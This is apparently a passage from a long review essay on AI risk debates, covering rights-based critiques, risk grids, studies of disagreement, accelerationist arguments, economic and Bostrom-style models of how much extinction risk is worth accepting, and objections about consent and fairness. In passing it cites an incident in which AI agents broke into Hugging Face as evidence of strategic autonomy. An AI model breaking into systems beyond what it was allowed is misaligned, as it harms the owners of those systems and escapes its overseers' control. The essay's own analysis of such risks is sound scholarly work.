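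In medicine, for example, an enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A sceptic answers that clinical trials take years, so finding drugs faster won't help much. Kapoor and colleagues think the sceptic is right about the trials but should also ask how regulators could make them faster and still safe. Their new research organisation, STABL, will study such bottlenecks and test whether AI can do open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

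Those tests are useful because much of the dispute with the AI Futures Project concerns whether AI can speed up its own development. The chart is less fair to people who want a slowdown. Someone may want to slow AI because institutions adapt slowly. If regulators need five years to redesign clinical trials while AI's abilities multiply every year, that bottleneck is a reason to support delay. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, so some of the critics they put in the top left of the chart could belong in the top right.

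### Rights and risk registers

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its objections in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They argue that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask how to align it when they should first ask whether anyone should build it. They also argue that multiplying a guessed probability by trillions of future lives makes a guess look like a measurement. In their view, the calculation seems neutral but favours concerns that are easy to count, because dignity and justice are hard to quantify.

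The organisation's example of a neglected danger resembles Kasirzadeh's scenario. In it, governments violate human rights, democracy weakens, countries lose the ability to cooperate, and then nobody can deal with a threat to everyone's survival. Loi and colleagues think this is about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they concede that researchers would have to test whether longtermists systematically neglect such chains of events.

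However, one can worry about extinction without counting future lives. Killing the 8 billion people alive today would violate their rights, whatever one thinks about people who may never exist. A government that refuses to name a probability is also still guessing, because if it spends nothing on a danger, it acts as though the danger were small or impossible to reduce.

AlgorithmWatch develops assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and wants the people affected to take part in them. It tested chatbots before elections in Germany and Switzerland and found that their safeguards failed to recognise and protect regional candidates. Its reporters investigate data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI. Governments that followed its lead would spend less time on whether AGI is coming and more on who is responsible for the systems already in use.

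Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, make a less political proposal. Companies routinely manage both likely small losses and unlikely disasters. A chemical firm, for example, tries to prevent spills this year and also plans for a future in which nobody will buy its product. Sætra and Danaher suggest plotting AI's dangers in the same way, on a grid of likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination as extremely high likelihood and lower impact.

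Managers can then *tolerate* a risk, *treat* it by making it less likely or less harmful, *transfer* it to someone else, such as an insurer, or *terminate* the activity that causes it. A city might treat bias in its benefits software with regular audits, and terminate a plan to let AI run the water supply. Nobody can transfer the risk of extinction, because no insurer would survive to pay. Effort should be proportionate to the risk, so acknowledging a small chance of catastrophe doesn't commit anyone to a moratorium.

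A risk grid makes people state their assumptions, but the ranking can depend on the scale. If officials score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them, discrimination might get 5 × 3 = 15 and extinction 1 × 5 = 5, which puts discrimination first. But if a likelihood of 1 means one chance in 1,000, the expected death toll from extinction would be 8 million, which an impact score capped at 5 can't show. Officials therefore need the estimates behind the scores before they rank the harms.

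Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse to use the grid at all. In Gebru and Torres's view, putting extinction on the grid already gives a harmful ideology a place in policy. Sætra and Danaher suggest discussing the size of a risk separately from the political effects of talking about it. A critic could then accept that the risk of extinction belongs on the grid and still object that AI companies profit from the publicity.

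### What the sides disagree about

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the two camps are largely stereotypes. Both camps want strong regulation and believe technology companies usually neglect their responsibilities. Their root disagreement is arguably over how likely AI is to escape control. Bristow et al. also see a difference in values: one side tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while the other gives priority to people who are already badly off.

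In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) treats the first difference as by far the most important. He argues that there is a strong case for spending the money elsewhere if existential risk is imaginary, but that silencing people who work on it is a serious mistake if the risk is real. He thinks uncertainty does not justify assuming that superhuman AI is decades away.

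Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort the premises by type. They then paired optimists with pessimists and identified *root* disagreements, those that did not follow from another disagreement. The table compares how often each type of premise occurred with how often it was at the root of a dispute.

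| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

The guests talked a lot about current facts but seldom disagreed about them. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can control a system that rewrites itself, and says there would be no second chance. Whether precaution is premature depends on these beliefs, because waiting for evidence makes sense only if people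 can recover from early mistakes.

The researchers conclude that research could narrow much of the disagreement. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. But the study compared people who think a particular risk is serious with people who don't. It did not examine whether biased software should take priority over the risk of extinction, and Bristow and colleagues suggest that values may matter more on that question. On AI companions, for instance, the guests often disagreed about what counts as a good human relationship, and further evidence may not settle that.

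### A demand for observed evidence

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) defends the division that most of these writers reject. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, calls job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power "observable", and superintelligence "speculative". El Louadi's reason is that, as of November 2025, nobody had seen AI that keeps improving itself, AI that acts strategically on its own, or deadly misalignment that engineers can't fix. El Louadi concludes that the fear of extinction mainly serves to distract people from powerful companies.

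Events in 2026 bear on the first two premises. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic weakens El Louadi's claim that humans supply the breakthroughs and AI adds little, but it doesn't show that AI can keep improving itself without people. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against the claim that AI lacks strategic autonomy, although the agents' goal was much smaller than world domination. Neither shows that misalignment is deadly or impossible to fix, so the third premise stands.

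El Louadi treats shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as a sign of diminishing returns, but this measurement was weak from the start because no model can score above 100% and gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. Gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. METR's time horizons have no such ceiling, and they have grown faster. The "observable" category also includes a forecast, an estimate of more than 300 million jobs "at risk".

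El Louadi also argues that 60 years without an intelligence explosion should make people doubt that one is coming. How much doubt is reasonable depends on whether the theory predicted an explosion by now. Good expected one only after machines became better than people at designing machines. Suppose someone gives the theory even odds, and thinks that if it is true there was a 5% chance of seeing an explosion by November 2025. Not having seen one should lower the estimate only to

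0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 49%.

The evidence will be more informative once AI can do most AI research. If progress still doesn't accelerate then, people who expect an explosion will find it much harder to explain why.

El Louadi wants governments to shift their attention from superintelligence to job losses, bias and the few companies that control most of the computing power. Governments could act on this concentration of computing power without accepting the three premises. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI companies will use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, so they too have reason to want limits on the companies' power.

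## The case for faster development and the models that weigh it against risk, 2023 to 2026

Almost everyone in the debate so far has wanted AI companies to be more careful, whether with hiring software or superintelligence. Accelerationists answer that caution also harms people. Between 2023 and 2026, several economists and Nick Bostrom built models to weigh the harm of delay against the risk of catastrophe. Depending on the assumptions, the best policy in these models is to shut AI down at once, spread it through the economy over half a century, or launch superintelligence within months.

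### Deaths from delay

The investor Marc Andreessen made the moral case for faster development most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing the AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder". His list of enemies includes both existential risk and "tech ethics", so he opposes both sides of the dispute over whether existential risk distracts from present harms. He also lists the precautionary principle, which he thinks would have stopped nearly all progress since people first used fire. An online movement called effective accelerationism shares his enthusiasm, but some of its members wouldn't mind if AI eventually replaced humanity, which is hard to reconcile with an argument about saving lives.

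One serious argument for faster development is that delay can also cause deaths. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because they will hear from the victims if they approve a dangerous drug, but nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year earlier. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent half of these deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 31 million preventable deaths that no newspaper would attribute to it.

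Delaying an AI system leads to more deaths only if the system would have saved more people than it killed, so the claim that any delay does so is too broad. If a company spends six months fixing a program that recommends wrong doses, the delay harms some patients and helps others, and someone has to compare how many are in each group.

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thought they might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. They could prevent nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei expected some delays to remain even with such intelligence, since cells take time to grow and clinical trials take time to run. He also saw AI's risks as the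 main thing standing between people and this future. Häggström nonetheless classes a more recent paper by Amodei as accelerationist.

The benefits researchers had measured by 2026 are much smaller. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance, and the trial did not test whether fewer women died. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, which gives people another day to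 leave.

Neither of these programs is highly capable AI as defined at the start. The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would not have affected either program. The trial is a good reason to use more AI in hospitals, but it is weak evidence that pausing the most powerful systems would cause deaths. A cure for ageing and extinction are both forecasts, and people who dismiss one for lack of observed evidence should apply the same standard to the other.

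### Income against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth, first in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and then in a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the simpler of the working paper's two models, each year of using advanced AI raises income by 10%, compared with the 2% a year Americans are used to. Each year also carries a chance that everyone dies. Jones tries 1% and 2%, and admits that he made both numbers up.

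Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Another year of AI adds a fraction *g* to everyone's income, but with probability *δ* it destroys lives that are worth *v* for every year they would have lasted. People should therefore carry on as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*, or

*v* < *g* / *δ*.

Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so *v* is roughly 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, *g* / *δ* is 10, which is above *v*, so AI is worth using. At 2%, *g* / *δ* is 5, which is below *v*, so people should shut it down immediately.

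When the risk is 1%, they should still stop eventually. As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them and a year of life becomes worth more dollars, so *v* rises until it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

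With *γ* at 1, income has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and the chance that humanity dies out in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With *γ* at 2, *v* reaches 10 once income has risen by 57%, so people stop using AI after 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. Two governments could agree on every fact about AI and still differ this much about how long to use it, because one thinks money matters more to people who are already comfortable.

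In this model, poorer people should be willing to accept more risk. With *γ* at 2, someone on half the average American income values a year of life at only 2.5 years' income and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, compared with up to 1.7% for the average American.

In his richer model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt AI, and allows that AI may also lengthen their lives. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

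| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If *γ* is 2 and life on today's average income has a value of 6, unlimited income raises that value only to 7, which may seem a surprisingly small gain. It would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death, or about 14%. Once future years are discounted, ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%.

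Longer life doesn't lose its value in this way. In the model, the value of the future fades by 2% a year, half of it because people die and half because of discounting. If the death rate halves, it fades by only 1.5% a year, which makes the future worth a third more. It makes sense to accept a risk of up to 25% for that gain, even if nobody gets richer. Medicine therefore accounts for most of the 29% in the table, and a person who cares little about more money could still have a strong reason to want superintelligence.

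With infinite income and *γ* at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they get longer. The second result is surprising because longtermists usually want to avoid risking extinction. The acceptable risk rises partly because births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster and the model counts all the extra people. When Jones fixes the number of births instead, doubling the length of life still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

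The model's result also depends heavily on limiting the choice to adopting AI now or never having it. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* reached the opposite conclusion because it compared having advanced technology now with having it later. If people could get the same medicine in a century at a tenth of the risk, someone who cared equally about all generations would wait. Jones concedes that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk.

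Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to allow for pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had settled on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the code corrected, some pauses are worthwhile in the model. Jones has also considered how much to spend on reducing the risk, the subject of a paper listed in his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025). His earlier figures suggest that the amount could be large. If people value a life at $10 million, cutting everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average consumption.

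### Harm that people can't undo

MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) covers harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and measures them in lost output. Some of these harms are hard to undo. For instance, schools may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it is clear that pupils are learning less.

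In the main example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. There is a 20% chance that the new technology leads to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. A disaster would cost each sector that uses the new technology between one and five times what the sector produces with it, and half of those sectors would be unable to switch back to the old one.

Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, which falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years. Society should therefore begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as it becomes more confident. In the example, it takes about 40 years for every sector to adopt the technology.

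If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason is that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay takes away little of them, while an irreversible disaster could spoil them all. This is nearly the reverse of Andreessen's argument, since a more promising technology becomes a reason for more patience. The reasoning holds only in sectors where the possible damage is larger than the benefit. Where the damage would be small, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

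Without intervention, companies adopt AI too early because other people bear part of the damage. A social media platform, for example, may profit from disinformation that weakens democracy. A tax on AI use can slow the platform's adoption, but a uniform rate can't change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxes that differ by sector or, where that is impractical, a temporary ban in the sectors where AI could do the most harm.

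One argument for waiting depends on people learning about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024) shows that if people learn mainly through use, faster adoption can be better because it exposes harm sooner, especially when they can still abandon the technology. Which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. A trial on one hospital ward can expose faulty sepsis software, but nobody can run a similar trial to learn how likely extinction is.

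The model also assumes that AI produces more goods but doesn't lengthen anyone's life. Longer life is the benefit that matters most to Andreessen and Amodei, and Jones's figures show that including it can make a large difference.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette, a comparison its opponents sometimes make. The patient will die of the disease without the operation, whereas a healthy person has nothing to gain from playing Russian roulette. His 2026 paper on timing takes a person-affecting view, which here means considering only people alive today, all of whom will die fairly soon if medicine doesn't change much.

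It begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If the same fraction *m* of people dies every year, the average person has 1/*m* years left, so a death rate of one in 40 means 40 more years. Multiplying by the quality of life *q* gives the value of those years. Let a small 0 stand for life without superintelligence and a small 1 for life after a successful launch, and let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching is then better on average if

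(1 − *x*) × *q*₁ / *m*₁ > *q*₀ / *m*₀.

Dividing both sides by *q*₁ / *m*₁ and rearranging gives the largest risk worth taking:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people die at a rate of about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If people live that long instead of another 40 years, with no change in quality of life, the limit on acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If they gain just 20 years, and so have 60 left, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good, it rises to 67%.

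The formula permits such extreme gambles because it compares averages. With a 97% risk, everyone would die at once in 97 cases out of 100, and the average would still be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can expect without superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't recommend a policy on this basis. The calculation also leaves out the most obvious alternative, launching later when the risk is lower.

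### How long to wait

Suppose the risk of extinction at launch is *p* and safety research reduces it at a yearly rate *r*. Waiting a short time lowers the risk by *r* × *p* a year, and each bit of that reduction is worth 1/*m*₁ years of life to everybody. People also get to live through the time they spend waiting. But a fraction *m*₀ of them dies each year before the launch, and each of these people loses a chance of 1 − *p* to live another 1/*m*₁ years. Multiplying everything by *m*₁ gives a simple rule. It is worth waiting as long as

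*r* × *p* + *m*₁ > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*).

The left side is the gain from waiting and the right side is the cost. They are equal when the risk has fallen to

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks steadily, it reaches this level after

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀ / *p**)

years, which is the same formula as in the paper's first appendix. If *p*₀ is already below *p**, the best time to launch is now.

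If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the rate *r* is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. With *m*₀ at 0.025 and *m*₁ at 0.0007, *p** is 18.6%. The risk takes 0.67 years, or about eight months, to fall from 20% to that level. If it starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years. Both results match Bostrom's table, but another entry in the table is wrong. It lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, while the formula gives 31.4, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the paper.

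A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not make the launch safer. Even after nine years, the launch takes place at the same 18.6% risk, slightly more than the 16.7% risk of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Bostrom could answer that the patient is dying anyway, which is the point of his comparison, but anyone who likes the comparison should know how dangerous the operation is.

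Faster safety work makes the launch safer. If the risk halves every year, someone who starts at 20% should wait 2.6 years and launch when it has fallen to about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and the rule is to launch at once. Waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting.

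### Discounting and people who can't wait

Living another 1,400 years is worth less to someone who cares less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 more years of life on average are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 more years are worth about 33. The largest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never drops from 97% to 44%. The eight-month wait grows to 2.6 years, and the wait from a 50% risk grows to 11.3 years.

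Discounting produces strange results in extreme cases. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by a thousandth each year, the model's optimal wait is 825 years, which amounts to never launching for people alive today, since they will all be dead by then.

If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the optimal wait instead, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good, the optimal wait at a 20% starting risk falls to zero. Bostrom then accounts for most people valuing an extra decade less when they already have centuries ahead of them. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. With a moderate allowance for this, the optimal wait is about a year at a 20% starting risk and 8.4 years at 50%.

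The best date also differs between people. With a death rate of one in five, the same formula implies that an 85-year-old with five years left should want an immediate launch unless the risk is above 65%. Someone with 60 years left would wait about four years if the risk started at 20%. Many moral theories give extra weight to people who are badly off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier date, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many of them will not live to benefit from a later, safer launch. Poor countries have younger populations than rich ones, but their people still have fewer years left on average.

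One could object that an 85-year-old has had a full life and that a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to reach old age. If years beyond about 70 add little, superintelligence has less to offer and the young have more to lose, so the best date to launch it is much later. Bostrom replies that old people now suffer from illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether their claim to another thousand years outweighs a young person's claim to the next fifty.

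### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far, safety research has reduced the risk at a steady rate. Bostrom expects this research to progress faster once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, developers take five years to build the system, and the risk falls by 10% a year during that time. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before slowing down again.

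In the model, a risk that starts at 20% falls to about 12% by the time the system is ready, and to about 8% over the next 3.6 months. Roughly 0.75% of the population dies during those months, so waiting does much more good than harm. Over the following year, the risk falls by only two more percentage points while 2.5% of people die, so the best pause is 3.6 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

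If developers in the same scenario can also choose how quickly to build the system, and the starting risk is 20%, their best plan is to have it ready immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The chance of extinction is then about 10% instead of 8%, but the benefits arrive four years earlier. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and be prepared to slow down just before full deployment.

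The plan depends on the 70% rate, which Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured. It also assumes that rushing to build the system won't make it harder to make safe. The two halves of the advice may conflict in practice. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions, and he notes that such leads now amount to a few months. A race to build the system could leave the winner with no time for that pause.

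Bostrom models a series of safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones. In the five-year scenario, when developers don't know the starting risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly. In either case, testing helps only if developers are willing to delay a launch when a system fails.

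### Which assumptions matter most

A 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is a useful test case for the model, because one can change a single assumption at a time and see how it affects the eight-month wait.

| What changes | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months |
| Safety work makes no progress | None |
| The risk halves every year | 2.6 years |
| A 3% discount rate | 2.6 years |
| A 3% discount rate, and life is twice as good afterwards | None |
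| Success brings 60 years of life instead of 1,400 | 11 years |
| People die at the rate they actually die today | About 11 years |
| People give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | About 11 years |

The promise of rejuvenation has one of the largest effects. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, *p** falls from 18.6% to 6.4%, and reaching that level takes 11 years. If it adds no years, no risk is worth taking in the model.

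Because 1,400 years is so long, the model can favour launching even if rejuvenation is unlikely. Suppose a successful launch has a 1% chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and a 99% chance of changing nothing. Average remaining life expectancy after a successful launch is then 53.6 years, and launching is better than never launching if the risk of extinction is below 25%. With a 3% discount rate, that limit falls to less than 1%. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would cure ageing but still finds the model convincing is therefore relying on a small chance of an enormous reward, much as in Pascal's mugging.

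A less obvious problem is the death rate, which Bostrom sets at 2.5% a year to give an average of 40 years of remaining life. In a population of 8 billion, that is 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million in his own introduction. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, but most deaths actually come late in life, so matching the 40-year average exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. At today's rate of about 0.8%, the wait is roughly 11 years. This is a little too long, since the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they get older, but the correct figure is still much closer to a decade than to eight months.

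The difference is greatest for young people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that everyone would have in the model after a successful launch, so that person loses almost nothing by waiting a few years.

If safety work stalls, in the model, an immediate launch is best at any risk below 97%, since waiting wouldn't make it safer. That makes sense if superintelligence is the only way to a much longer life, but ordinary medicine, or AI built only for medical research, might also slow ageing. Bostrom accepts that this could justify much longer delays. For a system with an 80% risk that was ready today, for example, the best pause would rise from 6.3 years to 18 if death rates fell just as far without it. In the comments on his paper, one reader complained that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it is the most reasonable alternative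 to risking extinction. The complaint seems fair, since the comparison with surgery works only if the patient has no safer treatment.

A pause can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that work could move to less cooperative countries or military programmes, that rules could add paperwork without adding safety, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. Progress in chips and algorithms might also continue during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ends. If the risk starts at 20% and there is an even chance that a pause achieves nothing, the expected gain from waiting is about 1.1% a year and the loss is 2%, so the eight-month wait is no longer worthwhile. But at today's actual death rate the loss is only about 0.6%, so a pause could fail quite often and still do more good than harm.

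The last row of the table comes from a reader who changed the model slightly to include people who care about future generations. If these people are willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy, it is still more than 1,000 years. They launch after 11 years instead of eight months, and by then the risk of extinction has fallen from 18.6% to about 6%.

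## Objections of principle to trading risk for speed, 2023 to 2026

Economists and Bostrom have calculated how much risk of extinction from AI would be worth taking, but their calculations leave out consent, which would be needed even if people were certain to live longer as a result. Better numbers would not satisfy many of their critics, who object that nobody has agreed to the risk, that the people who bear it may not get the benefit, and that the calculations omit things people value besides their own remaining years.

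### Consent

In a reply to Bostrom's paper on timing, Häggström calls its omission of consent shockingly elitist. He had argued for the importance of consent earlier, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), which imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift for a ship. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver and all three passengers. The driver at least asks the passengers, who would refuse. The head of an AI company who releases a more capable system may be risking eight billion lives, and has asked almost none of those people.

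In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 pause letter, made public consent one of its demands. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories.

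The institute published an American poll with the statement, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95% may include people who have no opinion or who would welcome a race with a few rules. The 64% is better evidence, but it covers only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

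Consent by billions of people is hard to define. In medicine, every patient can refuse. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who saw a dilemma in extending this rule to large engineering projects. If everyone has a veto, one person can stop any project that affects many people, but without a veto some people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent. Häggström therefore asks only for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

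Even majority consent would be hard to establish. More than two billion people are children, and many adults live under governments that don't hold free elections. A treaty ratified by elected parliaments would be a weaker form of consent, but it would give the public more say than it has when a company's board decides.

The best reply is that people who reject superintelligence also impose their choice on others. If 60% of the world votes to wait ten years, some people in the other 40% will die of diseases that it might have cured. But most people distinguish between failing to rescue someone and endangering a third person to rescue them. A patient with heart failure may choose a dangerous operation, but not one with a 10% chance of blowing up the hospital. The distinction is less clear for superintelligence, because the people it endangers might also be cured by it.

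Bostrom replied to critics in the comments on his paper that working out the odds of an operation can be useful no matter who makes the final decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. He also expects that the process that settles the matter won't be the most legitimate one, so he thinks it more useful to ask how people with some influence should use that influence. This is less satisfying, because the people with the most influence are in the best position to make the process more legitimate.

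The statement also does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support. Russell, who signed it, says it is not a ban in the usual sense because it only requires adequate safety measures. But if experts disagree as much in 20 years as they do now, the ban would still be in force.

### Who bears the risk and who benefits

Building superintelligence would expose everyone alive to a risk of extinction, but the benefits might reach only some of them. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing them all. If it doesn't, the richest billion people live another 100 years, and the other seven billion still live another 40. Each rich person gains 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50 expected years, and everyone else loses 4. The gains add up to 50 billion years and the losses to 28 billion, so a planner who looks only at the total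 would go ahead even though seven out of eight people would be worse off.

Bostrom's argument that concern for the worst off favours speed works only if the cure reaches them in time. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, but a decade later most Africans who needed the drugs still weren't getting them. Most patients in poor countries did eventually get treatment, and delayed access doesn't justify withholding a medicine from everyone. But it is a reason not to count people as beneficiaries until someone has a plan for treating them.

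Within countries, the objection is that some people are being harmed now for benefits that others will enjoy. Workers who filter disturbing chatbot output and job applicants rejected by biased software are already being harmed, while the cures meant to justify that harm may never come. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, similarly warns that a few large companies might keep the value that AI creates. It quotes Francis as saying that technology that worsens inequality "can never count as true progress".

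Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The losers object that they haven't actually been paid. An accelerationist can answer that governments should tax the winners and enforce discrimination laws, because stopping work on superintelligence won't make today's hiring software any fairer. This seems right, but if Kulveit and colleagues are correct that people will lose political influence once companies no longer need their work, governments should settle the terms of compensation before that happens.

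One reader of Bostrom's paper raised a more disturbing problem of fairness. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence is worth up to a 97% risk of killing everyone. A planner who cares only about average length of life would be equally willing to kill 97% of people for certain, about 7.8 billion, so that the other 240 million could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, but in one respect it is better than the gamble, because the survivors could have children and carry on what the dead had valued.

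Bostrom replied that the model calculates the risk at which average life expectancy stops rising, but doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. But anyone who accepts this distinction concedes that a rise in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify an act.

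### Descendants and the survival of culture

If everyone alive became infertile tomorrow but went on to live a long and happy life, most people would think it a catastrophe, but on the person-affecting view, at least in the form Bostrom used for his 2026 paper, it would be no loss. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew humanity would end soon after their deaths. A researcher might give up on a cancer cure that was still 50 years away, and a composer might stop writing. If Scheffler is right, the end of humanity would harm people alive today even if none of them died early.

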